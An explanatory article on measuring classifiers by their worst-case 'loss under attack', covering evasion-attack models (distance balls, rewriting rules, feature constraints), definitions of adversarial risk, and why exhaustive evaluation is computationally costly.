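# Loss under attack: measuring a classifier by its worst case, and why the exact value is hard to compute

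## What does loss under attack measure that ordinary test loss misses?

Loss under attack measures how badly a classifier performs when somebody alters its inputs on purpose. A classifier is a program that takes a list of feature values (such as a loan applicant's income, age and marital status, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse it". Its developers fit it to training data and then judge it on a test set of examples that they kept out of training. Each example, called an instance, is a list of feature values x with its correct label y. A loss function turns the classifier's mistakes on the test set into a single number. The simplest is the error rate, the fraction of instances that the classifier gets wrong.

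A low test error rate predicts a low error rate on future inputs only if those inputs resemble the test set, and people with a stake in the prediction can alter their inputs so that they don't. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) gives the example of a credit company whose model favours unmarried applicants. A married customer who discovers or guesses this can misstate her marital status and get a loan for which she does not qualify. The model's error rate on the company's test set does not reflect this, because nobody in the test set was lying to exploit the model.

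Researchers call this an evasion attack: a change to an input, made after training, that is meant to cause a wrong prediction. In the setting of *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), the attacker can modify test data but not training data. Tampering with training data is a separate attack called poisoning. The taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), lists both among the most widely studied and effective attacks. Besides the loan applicant, common examples of evasion are malware rewritten until a detector classifies it as legitimate software, and images that look unchanged to a person but that a neural network misclassifies. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) cites the malware and image examples.

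### The definition

Measuring exposure to evasion requires specifying what the attacker can do. This is usually done with a function A that gives, for each instance x, the set A(x) of all inputs the attacker could turn it into. For the loan applicant, A(x) might have just two members, the honest form and the same form with a different marital status. The honest form is included because an attacker can always do nothing. The correct label y stays the same because lying on the form doesn't make the applicant creditworthy.

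Now take a test set D and replace every x in it with some member of A(x), leaving the labels alone. The result is a corrupted test set D′. There are usually a great many of these, and A(D) stands for the collection of them all. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese define the loss under attack of a classifier h as the largest ordinary loss L that any of them produces:

Lᴬ(h, D) = max { L(h, D′) : D′ ∈ A(D) }

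The loss under attack is never lower than the clean loss (the loss with no attacker), because A(D) includes the unmodified test set D.

Read literally, the definition asks for a search over entire datasets, which sounds hopeless. For the most common losses it is not quite that bad. Suppose that the loss is a sum in which each instance contributes its own term ℓ(h(x), y), and suppose that the attacker can treat every instance separately, with no regard to what happened to the others. Then the maximum of the sum is the sum of the maxima:

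Lᴬ(h, D) = Σ max { ℓ(h(z), y) : z ∈ A(x) }, with the sum running over all (x, y) in D

The loss on any corrupted test set is at most the right-hand side, because each of its terms is at most the maximum for that instance. The attacker can reach the right-hand side by picking the worst z for every x, since all those picks can belong to the same corrupted test set. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues rely on this step in *Treant*, a paper on training decision trees that resist evasion, and state the assumption that the attacker runs independent attacks on the instances.

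For the error rate, an instance contributes 1 if the classifier is wrong on at least one member of A(x), and 0 if it is right on all of them. An instance is robust if it contributes 0. The error rate under attack is the fraction of test instances that are not robust, and robust accuracy is one minus that fraction.

### Four instances, worked through

Suppose a classifier uses a single feature and predicts +1 when the feature is at most 5, and −1 otherwise. The attacker can lower the feature by up to 2 but cannot raise it. (This simplifies an example from Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, in which an attacker flips a small decision tree's correct prediction for the point (6, 8) by changing the point to (5, 8).) The test set has four instances.

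| Feature value | Correct label | Clean prediction | Values within reach | Worst prediction within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 to 6 | +1 (wrong) |
| 7.5 | −1 | −1 | 5.5 to 7.5 | −1 (right) |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 1 to 3 | +1 (right) |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 2 to 4 | +1 (wrong) |

With no attacker, the classifier misclassifies only the instance at 4, so the clean error rate is 1/4. The attacker can also make it misclassify the instance at 6, because lowering that instance by 1 is enough to reach the threshold. The classifier still gets the instance at 7.5 right, because the attacker can lower it only to 5.5. The error rate under attack is therefore 2/4.

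The instance at 4 counts toward the loss under attack even though the attacker did nothing to cause the mistake, because an attacker who wants a wrong prediction can leave the input alone when the prediction is already wrong. This would hold even if the attacker could also raise the feature by 2. The attacker could then move the instance from 4 to 6, where the classifier would get it right, but would have no reason to do so. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) separates the two sources of error in its definition of accuracy under attack. E is the set of instances that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and E′ is the set of instances that it gets right but that some attack can flip. Accuracy under attack is the share of the test set outside both. Here E contains the instance at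 4 and E′ contains the instance at 6.

A high error rate under attack can therefore come from a fragile classifier or from one that is inaccurate even without an attack. The clean error rate should be reported alongside it, because the difference between the two (1/4 in the example) is the error that the attack adds.

The loss under attack also depends on how far the attacker can go. *Evaluating the Evaluators* distinguishes attacks that do the most harm within a fixed limit from attacks that look for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The loss under attack is defined for a fixed limit, but the smallest changes are enough to work it out for every limit. In the example, the instance at 4 needs a change of 0, the instance at 6 a change of 1, and the instance at 7.5 a change of 2.5. The instance at 3 stays correctly classified however far the attacker lowers it. So the error rate under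 attack is 1/4 while the limit is below 1, 2/4 from there until the limit reaches 2.5, and 3/4 for all larger limits. A single value therefore means little unless the limit is reported with it.

### When the instances do not separate

The decomposition into per-instance maxima needed two assumptions, and either can fail.

Adding up per-instance maxima assumes that the attacker has a separate limit for each instance. If the attacker in the example can lower each feature by up to 3, it can flip the instances at 6 and 7.5, and the error rate under attack is 3/4. Now suppose that 3 is the total for the whole test set, to divide as the attacker likes. Flipping both instances would take 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, so the attacker can flip only one, and the true error rate under attack drops to 2/4. Adding up per-instance maxima would still give 3/4. When instances share a limit, the sum is an upper bound on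 the damage and may be loose.

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) studies classifiers that have to cope with missing features, such as dead pixels in a camera or words that spammers stop using. In its main setting, the adversary deletes up to K features from each example and may choose different ones each time. In a variant, the adversary chooses one set of K features and deletes those from every example. The variant is less pessimistic, as Globerson and Roweis point out, because the first adversary could always imitate the second. But it is harder to analyse, because the single choice affects the loss on every example, and they saw no efficient alternative to trying every possible set of K features. Letting the attacker treat each example separately therefore overstates some real threats, but it also makes the worst case much easier to calculate, which I suspect is largely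 why the approach is popular.

The other assumption is that the loss is a sum over instances. AUC, a popular score, is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive instance above a randomly chosen negative one, so the effect of changing one instance's score depends on the scores of the others. If a test set has one positive instance with a score of 0.8 and one negative instance with a score of 0.6, and any score above 0.5 means a positive prediction, the classifier is wrong on the negative instance and its error rate is 1/2. An attacker who can only lower the positive instance's score to 0.55 leaves the error rate at 1/2, since 0.55 is still above the threshold. But the positive instance now ranks below the negative one, so AUC falls from 1 to 0.

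AUC is not a sum of per-instance losses, so the evaluator cannot maximise the loss on each instance and add up the results. The attacker still has a simple best plan, which is to push every positive instance's score as low as possible and every negative instance's score as high as possible. But the evaluator has to recompute AUC on the whole corrupted test set, and an attack that searches only for flipped predictions will miss score changes that lower AUC without flipping a prediction. *Treant* reports AUC under attack alongside accuracy and F1, which is also not a sum over instances.

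### What "pessimistic" means

Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese say their definition rests on the "pessimistic assumption" that the attacker finds the most damaging changes. In practice, this means the attacker knows the model. *Treant* explicitly assumes an attacker who has complete knowledge of the trained trees, including which features they test and at which thresholds, and who acts only after the developers have finished building them. If any member of A(x) fools the classifier, the attacker is certain to use it.

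Loss under attack also counts errors that nobody has a motive to cause. A real loan applicant lies to get the loan, but the definition treats even a deserving applicant as an attacker who would lie to be refused if the form allowed it. The set A(x) depends on the features and not on the correct label, so it cannot by itself exempt people who have no reason to cheat.

Suppose that random noise from a faulty sensor, rather than an attacker, lowers the feature in the four-instance example by an amount uniform between 0 and 2. Whatever the drop, the classifier gets the instance at 4 wrong and the instances at 7.5 and 3 right. It gets the instance at 6 wrong only when the drop is at least 1, which happens half the time. The expected error rate is (1 + 1/2)/4, or 0.375, between the clean value of 0.25 and the value under attack of 0.5.

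If the instance at 6 moves to 6.99, the attacker can still just reach the threshold, so the error rate under attack stays at 0.5. The noise now causes a mistake only when it lowers the value by at least 1.99, which happens one time in two hundred, so the expected error rate falls to about 0.251. Anyone testing this classifier with random perturbations would conclude that it is hardly affected, which is correct if the perturbations come from a faulty sensor but wrong if an opponent chooses them.

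An average over A(x) cannot exceed the maximum over A(x), so the loss under attack is also an upper bound on the expected loss from any noise that stays within the same sets. Globerson and Roweis chose the worst case partly because they then did not have to guess how features would go missing. Their experiments give some idea of how much stronger a deliberate adversary is than random deletion. They trained classifiers to tell handwritten 4s from 7s under worst-case deletion, then tested them on images with 50 pixels deleted at random. The test error fell as they raised the number of pixels the training adversary could delete to 25, but raising it further did not help. They had not expected the two numbers to match, because the adversary chooses which pixels to delete and the test deletions were random.

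### From a training objective to a yardstick

Globerson and Roweis wanted a better classifier, and the worst case entered their work as something to minimise during training. The same is true of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who gave the idea the form in which most researchers now know it. Write θ for the parameters of a neural network, δ for a perturbation and S for the set of perturbations open to the attacker. Their objective is

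min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the distribution from which the data come. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: given this network and this input, find the perturbation that hurts most. The outer minimum is the developer's problem: choose parameters for which even that perturbation does little harm. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald. What they wanted from it was a guarantee. Earlier defences had blocked particular attacks, whereas a network with a small inner maximum withstands every attack in S, including those that nobody has invented yet.

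The guarantee holds only if someone has found the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues searched for it by repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that raises the loss, starting from many random points, and the searches ended at similar values. They took this as evidence that the problem is tractable in practice, but granted that isolated and much worse perturbations might exist. They measured their reported accuracies, above 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on a set of small photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried, so the true robust accuracy could be lower.

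Minimising the inner maximum is a different task from minimising the clean loss, as a toy example in *Treant* illustrates. Seven training instances have the target values −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the loss is the sum of squared errors. A tree with a single threshold sends the first three instances left, where it predicts −1, and the other four right, where it predicts 2. The clean loss is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. But the attacker can push the third instance across the threshold, where its squared error rises from 1 to 4, so the loss under attack is 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 5.

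Suppose the developer expects this move and fits the predictions as though the third instance were already on the right. The predictions become −1.5 and 1.6, and the loss under attack falls to 3.7, but the clean loss rises from 2 to 3.39. A developer who looked only at clean loss would therefore pick the first tree.

The name comes from the same project. In the preprint of *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) adopted the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, but replaced the average over a distribution with a sum over a finite dataset. They called the solution of the inner maximisation "loss under attack", whereas Mądry and colleagues had used "adversarial loss" for the corresponding quantity. At this stage it was still mainly a quantity to minimise on training data, although the *Treant* experiments also measured how the finished trees performed under attack.

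Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese then focused on the measurement itself. Given a trained decision tree, an attacker and a test set, they ask how high an error rate the attacker can force. They call this certification, and they want the maximum rather than the result of a particular attack because a security claim isn't worth much if a cleverer attacker can break it. The maximum can be much higher than the ordinary test error. On a test set of wines, where the tree predicted whether a wine scored at least 6 out of 10 for quality, the error rate rose from 0.24 without an attacker to 0.38 with the strongest attacker they tried.

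## How is an attacker written as a map from each input to a set of inputs?

The error rate of 0.38 on the wine data holds for one particular attacker, who could make certain changes to a wine's measurements and no others. The attacker map A describes those changes. In full notation it is a function

A: X → 2^X

where X is the set of all possible inputs and 2^X is the set of all subsets of X. (A set with n members has 2ⁿ subsets, hence the notation.)

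The map specifies only which inputs the attacker can reach from each starting input. It does not specify how the attacker searches them, or whether the attacker has a full copy of the model, can only send it queries, or is guessing. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, treat these as separate choices. Their definitions only require a damaging input to exist within reach, even if finding it would take more computation than anyone has. An attacker with less time or knowledge picks from the same set and may miss the most damaging input, so the loss under attack is an upper bound on the harm that attacker can do.

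Enlarging the sets can raise the loss under attack but never lower it. Suppose a second attacker B can reach everything A can, so that A(x) ⊆ B(x) for every x. Then every corrupted test set available to A is also available to B, so B's maximum loss is at least as large as A's. An evaluator who isn't sure whether some change is possible can therefore include it and err towards overestimating the loss. When neither attacker's sets contain the other's, which attacker does more harm depends on the classifier. The ordering also applies only to the true maximum. An attack program may find a lower loss on a larger set, because it has more to search.

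### Distances, counts and one-way changes

For images the usual choice is a ball around the original:

A(x) = { z : ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε }

The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change to any single feature, so the attacker may change every feature at once by up to ε. The Euclidean norm ‖·‖₂ measures the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so ε limits the changes to all features combined. If there are two features and ε = 1, raising both by 0.8 stays inside the ‖·‖∞ ball but falls outside the ‖·‖₂ ball, because the Euclidean length of the change is about 1.13.

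Binary features can only flip, so the natural limit is on which ones, or how many. The simplest attacker has a fixed list F of K features:

A(x) = { z ∈ {0,1}ᵈ : z_j = x_j for every j outside F }

This suits an application form on which some answers are easy to fake and the bank verifies the rest. If the attacker can instead choose up to K features afresh for each instance, the set is a ball in Hamming distance:

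A(x) = { z ∈ {0,1}ᵈ : d_H(x, z) ≤ K }

The Hamming ball contains the fixed-list set, so for the same K a classifier's loss under attack is at least as high with the Hamming ball. Both sets grow quickly with K. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles* applies the same idea to real-valued features, letting the attacker change at most b of them, each by any amount. An attacker with a small b can still be strong. The paper cites an experiment in which changing one pixel per image cut the accuracy of a large image network to 16%.

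Malware authors face a different limit. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, describe a Windows program by m binary features, each of which records whether the program has some property. They assume that the attacker can add features without breaking the program but can never remove any:

A(x) = { z ∈ {0,1}ᵐ : x ∧ z = x }

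Here ∧ is a feature-by-feature AND, and the condition holds exactly when z has a 1 wherever x does. From [1,0,0] the attacker can reach [1,0,0], [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1]. From [0,1,1] it can reach only [0,1,1] and [1,1,1]. With a ball, if z is within reach of x, then x is within reach of z. That symmetry fails here, because from [1,1,1] the attacker can reach only [1,1,1].

In their training objective, Al-Dujaili and colleagues attack only the malicious files, because someone who writes a harmless program doesn't want it flagged. In effect, their map depends on the label as well as the features, with A(x, y) = {x} for harmless files. The same approach would exempt deserving loan applicants from the attack.

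For text, an instance is a sequence of words x = (w₁, …, wₙ), and each word w has a list Sub(w) of acceptable substitutes. An attacker who may replace up to K words has

A(x) = { (v₁, …, vₙ) : each vᵢ is wᵢ or a member of Sub(wᵢ), and vᵢ ≠ wᵢ for at most K positions }

The lists largely determine which inputs the attacker can choose, and they are hard to get right. If the list for "inexpensive" contains "cheap", a substitution can turn praise for a restaurant into a complaint. Substituting one word at a time can also break the grammar, as when "an apple" becomes "an pear". Similarly, a change to any other type of input can alter the correct label or make parts of the input inconsistent with each other.

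### The rewriting-rule attacker

Distances are a poor fit for a loan form, where some answers can change in one direction only and others cannot change at all. For such data Calzavara and colleagues introduced in *Treant* an attacker made of a pair (R, K), in which R is a set of rewriting rules and K is a budget for each instance. A rule has the form

[a, b] →(f, k) [δ₁, δ₂]

and four ingredients:

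- f is the feature that the rule changes.
- [a, b] is the precondition. The rule applies only while the current value of feature f lies in this interval.
- [δ₁, δ₂] is the range of change. The attacker adds any amount in this interval to feature f.
- k is the cost, which the attacker pays out of K each time it applies the rule.

The attacker may apply the rules in any order and any number of times within its budget, and A(x) is the set of all the inputs it can reach this way. A(x) always contains x, because the attacker may choose to apply no rules. Each application of a rule uses the same amount of budget whether it changes a feature by 0.1 or by the full amount the rule allows.

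The published example, from the paper on certifying decision trees, has a budget of 10 and two rules:

Rule 1: [0, 10] →(feature 1, cost 5) [−1, 0]

Rule 2: [5, 10] →(feature 2, cost 4) [0, 1]

Rule 1 lowers feature 1 by up to 1, and rule 2 raises feature 2 by up to 1. For the instance (6, 8), the attacker can afford three combinations that matter:

| Rules applied | Total cost | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
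|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 twice | 10 | 4 to 6 | 8 |
| Rule 2 twice | 8 | 6 | 8 to 10 |
| Each rule once | 9 | 5 to 6 | 8 to 9 |

Shorter sequences reach nothing new, and the cheapest longer one, rule 2 three times, costs 12. So

A((6, 8)) = ([4, 6] × {8}) ∪ ({6} × [8, 10]) ∪ ([5, 6] × [8, 9])

The decision tree in the example predicts the correct label, −1, at (6, 8), but predicts +1 when feature 1 is at most 5 and feature 2 is at most 10. The attacker can reach (5, 8) by applying rule 1 once, which is the attack Calzavara and colleagues give. With a budget below 5, the attacker could not apply rule 1, and the instance would be robust.

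This set is not a ball for any distance of the usual type. The points (5, 8) and (7, 8) are equally far from (6, 8), but only the first is within reach. Choosing a different centre doesn't make the set a ball either, because a ball contains the midpoint of any two of its points. Here (4, 8) and (5, 9) are within reach, but their midpoint (4.5, 8.5) is not, because reaching it would take two applications of rule 1 and one of rule 2, at a cost of 14.

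Because rules have preconditions, the biggest available step is not always the best one. If feature 2 starts at 9.5, an attacker who uses rule 2 at full strength raises it to 10.5, where the rule no longer applies. An attacker who first raises it only to 10 can use the rule again and reach 11.

Many of the simpler attackers are special cases. A rule for each feature with no precondition, an unlimited range and a cost of 1 gives the attacker who may change any K features. A rule that turns 0 into 1 gives the malware author's one-way changes. The ‖·‖∞ ball is harder to express with rules. To let the attacker move all d features by ε, the evaluator needs a budget for d applications, but the attacker could then apply them all to one feature and move it by dε. *Treant* therefore claims that rules cover or approximate the distance-based attackers.

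Calzavara and colleagues later generalised the description again, to any attacker that can be written as an imperative program. Their program picks a rule at random, picks a random amount from the rule's range, incurs the cost, and then either repeats or stops. A(x) is the set of all outputs that the program could produce. The program needs no strategy because the loss under attack is the maximum loss over all these outputs.

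### When the change alters the correct answer

For all of these sets, we assume that the correct label y stays correct for every member. That assumption is safe for the false marital status and for a virus padded with unused code. But an applicant might also improve her form by paying off a debt, which may change the right decision too.

Diochnos and colleagues call the assumption "truth proximity" and sort the definitions in the literature by what they do without it. Write h for the classifier and c(x) for the correct label of x. Each definition counts an instance x as an error if A(x) has a member z that meets a condition:

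- Error region: h(z) ≠ c(z). The prediction is wrong for the changed input.
- Corrupted instance: h(z) ≠ c(x). The prediction differs from the correct label of the original input.
- Prediction change: h(z) ≠ h(x). The prediction differs from the one for the original input.

Loss under attack keeps the label y fixed, so when it measures the error rate, it is the same as the corrupted-instance definition. If truth proximity holds, the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree. If the classifier is also right about every original input, all three definitions agree.

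To see them disagree, suppose that the correct label is +1 for values up to 5 and −1 above. The instance has the value 5.5, and the attacker can lower it by up to 1. Three classifiers each predict +1 up to some threshold:

| Threshold | Prediction at 5.5 | Error region | Corrupted instance | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 (right) | no error | error | error |
| 4 | −1 (right) | error | no error | no error |
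| 6 | +1 (wrong) | error | error | no error |

The classifier with threshold 5 is right about every possible input, but it still makes an error under the corrupted-instance definition, because its prediction correctly changes when the value falls to 5. The classifier with threshold 4 keeps predicting −1 when the correct label changes to +1, which is an error only under the error-region definition.

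A perfect classifier can have the highest possible risk under the corrupted-instance definition. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of the parity function, which outputs whether the number of 1s among some chosen bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer. So if the attacker may flip one bit, a classifier identical to the true function has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 and an error-region risk of 0.

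Diochnos and colleagues found large gaps for less contrived functions too. They studied classifiers that output "true" when all the bits on some list are 1, with inputs drawn uniformly at random. If the classifier's list has n bits, the attacker must flip n/2 + 2⁻ⁿ bits on average under the prediction-change definition. Under the error-region definition, the average is at most one more than the length of the classifier's list or the correct function's list, whichever is shorter.

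If a classifier lists 100 bits when the correct list has 5, its prediction-change robustness is about 50 flips, but its error-region robustness is at most 6. The classifier almost always outputs "false", and an attacker needs about 50 flips to make it output "true". But a few flips are enough to make the correct answer "true" while the classifier still outputs "false".

Both teams prefer the error-region definition for theory. Gourdeau and colleagues concede that applying it to a test set requires the correct label of every changed input, and nobody has labelled those. The corrupted-instance definition requires only the label y already in the test set. Anyone measuring loss under attack therefore has to define A so that it leaves out changes that could alter the correct answer. A hybrid definition, which Diochnos and colleagues attribute to Suggala and others, counts an error only when h(z)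 differs from both c(x) and c(z). With two labels, this is the same as deleting from A(x) every member whose correct label has changed and then applying the corrupted-instance definition.

If the sets that A assigns are too large, no classifier can have a low loss. Suppose the test set consists of the instance at 5.5 with label −1 and another at 4.5 with label +1. The attacker can lower the first to 4.5, where the classifier must give both the same answer and so gets at least one wrong. The error rate under attack is therefore at least 1/2. More generally, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) states that when the sets are balls of radius ε, zero risk is possible only if the two classes lie at least 2ε apart.

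Pydi and Jog consider only the corrupted-instance family, but they still find several definitions of risk in it, because authors describe the attacker differently. The attacker may choose the worst point in each ball, use a fixed function that moves every point by at most ε, move points at random within ε, or shift the whole data distribution so that no probability mass travels further than ε. Random moves give at least as much risk as a fixed function, and shifting the distribution gives at least as much as random moves. Much of the paper is about when these three risks are equal to each other and to the risk from the worst point in each ball.

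Some of the older definitions are not well defined, because the set of points from which an attacker can reach a mistake may be too irregular to have a probability. This problem arises only for averages over a continuous distribution. A test set is finite, so the evaluator only has to count instances. For the error rate, the maximum also always exists, because each instance contributes either 0 or 1.

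### Features that have to agree with each other

A rewriting rule's precondition depends only on the feature that the rule changes. If a form has both a monthly and an annual income, an attacker made of such rules can raise one and leave the other alone, which gives a form that no real applicant could plausibly submit. The remedy is to start from a simple set B(x) and keep only the members that satisfy a list of constraints T:

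A(x) = { z ∈ B(x) : z satisfies T }

Adding constraints can only remove members from an input's set, so the loss under attack falls or stays the same. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, distinguishes three types of constraint. The first covers features the attacker cannot change, such as age or blood type. The second, structural constraints, covers data types, ranges and encodings, and the third covers relations between features. The review found 13 studies that deal with all three.

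Encodings cause trouble even for a single answer. Data scientists usually store a category as several binary columns, exactly one of which is 1, so a married applicant might be [0,1,0] under the headings single, married and divorced. A Hamming ball of radius 1 around this point contains three changed versions, all invalid, in which the applicant is both single and married, both married and divorced, or none of the three. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that a valid switch from one category to another has a Hamming distance of 2. A ball of radius 2 includes both valid switches, but also the three invalid versions and a fourth, [1,1,1].

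Their evaluation tool, AURORA, rounds values and repairs categories so that attacks stay valid. It also gives implausible inputs less weight in the final score without excluding them, so a successful attack at twice the maximum plausible distance still counts for a tenth of a full success. This score is defensible as a summary, but it is not a loss under attack for any A, since an input is either in A(x) or not.

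Relations between features are harder to write down, and several recent attacks learn them from data. *CaFA* (2025) uses denial constraints, which are rules from database research that forbid certain combinations of values. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), the attack first changes the features, then checks the result against the mined rules with a logic solver and adjusts it if it breaks any. Other attacks build the constraints into the search. One attack in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) converts each constraint into a penalty that grows as the input violates it, so a ≤ b could become max(0, a − b). *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also penalises violations, and includes a way to learn constraints that nobody has specified.

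Mined constraints can be wrong in two ways. If they allow impossible inputs, A(x) is too large and the loss under attack comes out too high. If they exclude inputs that a real attacker could submit, A(x) is too small and the classifier looks safer than it is, which is the worse mistake for anyone making a security claim.

Constraints can also seem to protect a model more than they do. Earlier researchers believed that an older type of mined constraint made attacks much less successful, with at most 60% producing a feasible input that fooled the model. *CaFA* reports 87.6% under the same type of constraint using a better search, so much of the apparent protection had come from weak attacks.

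In malware detection, the constraints apply to the program, but the classifier receives only the program's features. *DeepTrust* (2025) represents an Android app as a binary vector with up to 1,461,078 entries. A changed vector may fool the detector without corresponding to any working app, so the study's benchmark has a separate track in which testers modify the apps themselves. *Phantomware* (2026) defines the attacker's set as all variants of a malware program that keep its malicious function. For some programs, no such variant evades the detector, so no attack algorithm can succeed. In the terms used here, those instances are robust.

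*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) removes the limit on the size of the change, because a virus's author can change many of its bytes with little loss. The attacker has a set M of transformations that preserve the program's behaviour, and can reach any program that some sequence of them produces. So if the attacker can get from program x to y and from y to z, it can also get from x to z. This is not true of a ball, because two steps of length 1 can lead out of a ball of radius 1.

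Their examples also show that the assumption "the attacker can only add" is not always safe. An attacker who replaces every call to the Windows function CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, but the feature for CreateFile goes from 1 to 0. The one-way set of Al-Dujaili and colleagues excludes that move, so a loss computed from it could be too low. Adding content can also lower a feature that is a proportion. For example, adding text strings to a file reduces the share of every byte value that the strings don't contain.

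## How many attacks would have to be checked one by one?

The most direct way to find the error rate under attack is to run the classifier on every member of A(x), for every test instance x, and look for a wrong prediction. If the sets are finite, this gives the exact error rate, but it may take too long if they have many members.

The attacker with a fixed list of K binary features can independently flip each one or leave it alone, so A(x) has 2^K members, including x itself. Checking them all for a test set of n instances therefore takes n · 2^K predictions. Calzavara and colleagues give this count in their paper on certifying decision trees as their reason for calling enumeration intractable.

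There are many more corrupted test sets than predictions to make. Each corrupted test set contains one version of each of the n instances, and each instance has 2^K versions, so there are (2^K)^n corrupted test sets. With K = 3 and n = 4, each instance has 8 versions, so there are 4 · 8 = 32 predictions to make but 8⁴ = 4,096 corrupted test sets.

The 32 predictions are enough because the loss is a sum over instances, so each instance's loss can be maximized separately. The evaluator keeps the version with the highest loss from each instance's 8 versions, and the four versions kept form the worst of the 4,096 test sets.

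The smaller count of n · 2^K predictions, plus some bookkeeping, is often enough even when the loss under attack is not a plain sum of maxima. If the instances share a limit, for example, the evaluator can record the successful attack on each one that uses the least of the limit, then apply these attacks starting with those that use the least. This maximises the number of errors. For AUC, the evaluator can record the most damaging score an attack can give each instance.

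### Two meanings of "flip K features"

An attacker who can flip five named features has 2⁵ = 32 versions of each instance. An attacker who can flip any five or fewer of d features has many more, because it also chooses which ones. There are C(d, i) ways to choose exactly i features out of d, so the number of versions is

C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, K)

For d = 100 and K = 5, the sum is 79,375,496.

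For fixed K, this sum grows roughly like d^K, which is polynomial in d. Doubling the number of features from 100 to 200 multiplies the count for K = 5 by about 33. If K grows along with d, the count grows exponentially. An attacker who can flip up to half of the features can reach more than half of all 2^d possible inputs, or over 6 × 10²⁹ inputs when d = 100.

Even when the number of possible attacks grows only polynomially, there can be too many to check one by one. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 binary features, and an attacker who can flip any five can produce about 2.5 trillion versions of it. At a million predictions a second, checking them would take four weeks per image.

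Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) encountered this growth when they studied typing errors in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. Their attacker could replace up to K letters, each with one particular neighbour on the keyboard. The short film review "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, which gives 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in all. One of the single typos, "sern" for "seen", changed a classifier's prediction. The attack program they tested had missed it, and they found it only by checking every version.

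Their test set also contained longer reviews. The largest counts for one review, including the original, were 206 versions with up to one typo, 21,116 with up to two and 1,436,026 with up to three, which match the formula for 205 changeable characters. They report that exhaustive checking was not feasible for four or more typos. For up to four, the formula gives about 73 million versions. On news articles, which were longer, they had to stop after two typos. A third would have raised the largest count from 260,282 to about 62 million.

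If an attacker can change any number of words in a text, and each word has its own list of allowed substitutes, the number of possible versions is the product of the lists' lengths, counting the original word as a member of each list. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found that film reviews had a median of 10³¹ versions under such an attacker, and that one review had 10²⁷¹. The median review therefore has about as many versions as an instance with 103 binary features that the attacker can flip.

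Images allow even more attacks. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 8, each has 17 possibilities (fewer near 0 or 255), so there are up to 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of the photograph.

### How long the checks take

The following times are for an attacker with K named binary features and a computer that makes a million predictions a second.

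| K | Versions per instance | Time per instance | Time for 10,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second | 2.9 hours |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes | 124 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 348 years |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 36 years | 357,000 years |

The checks don't depend on each other, so an evaluator can divide them among all available machines. But each extra feature doubles the number of checks, so a thousand times as much computing power can handle only about ten more features.

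The times in the table assume that the evaluator checks every version. Measuring the error rate often takes fewer checks, because an instance counts as an error once one version fools the classifier, and the evaluator can stop there. If the search starts with the unchanged input, it needs only one prediction for an instance that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. If m of the N versions fool the classifier and the search tries them in random order, it needs (N + 1)/(m + 1) predictions on average. With K = 30 and 1,000 successful attacks among the billion versions, that is about a million predictions, or one second.

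A robust instance has no successful attack, so the search must check all N versions, which takes the full 18 minutes. The more robust a classifier is, the longer it takes to measure. If 60% of the 10,000 instances are robust, checking them alone takes 75 days. The search also can't stop early for a graded loss such as squared error, because finding one damaging version does not rule out a worse one.

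It therefore helps to recognise robust instances without enumerating their versions. In their paper on feature partitioning, Calzavara and colleagues do this for forests that classify by majority vote. Each tree tests only some of the features to reach its prediction for x, and that prediction stays the same if the attacker changes none of them. So the evaluator can count how many trees test each feature when classifying x, then add up the k largest counts, where k is the number of features the attacker can change. If this total plus the number of trees that already misclassify x is less than half the forest, no attack can succeed. Only instances that fail this test need an exhaustive search.

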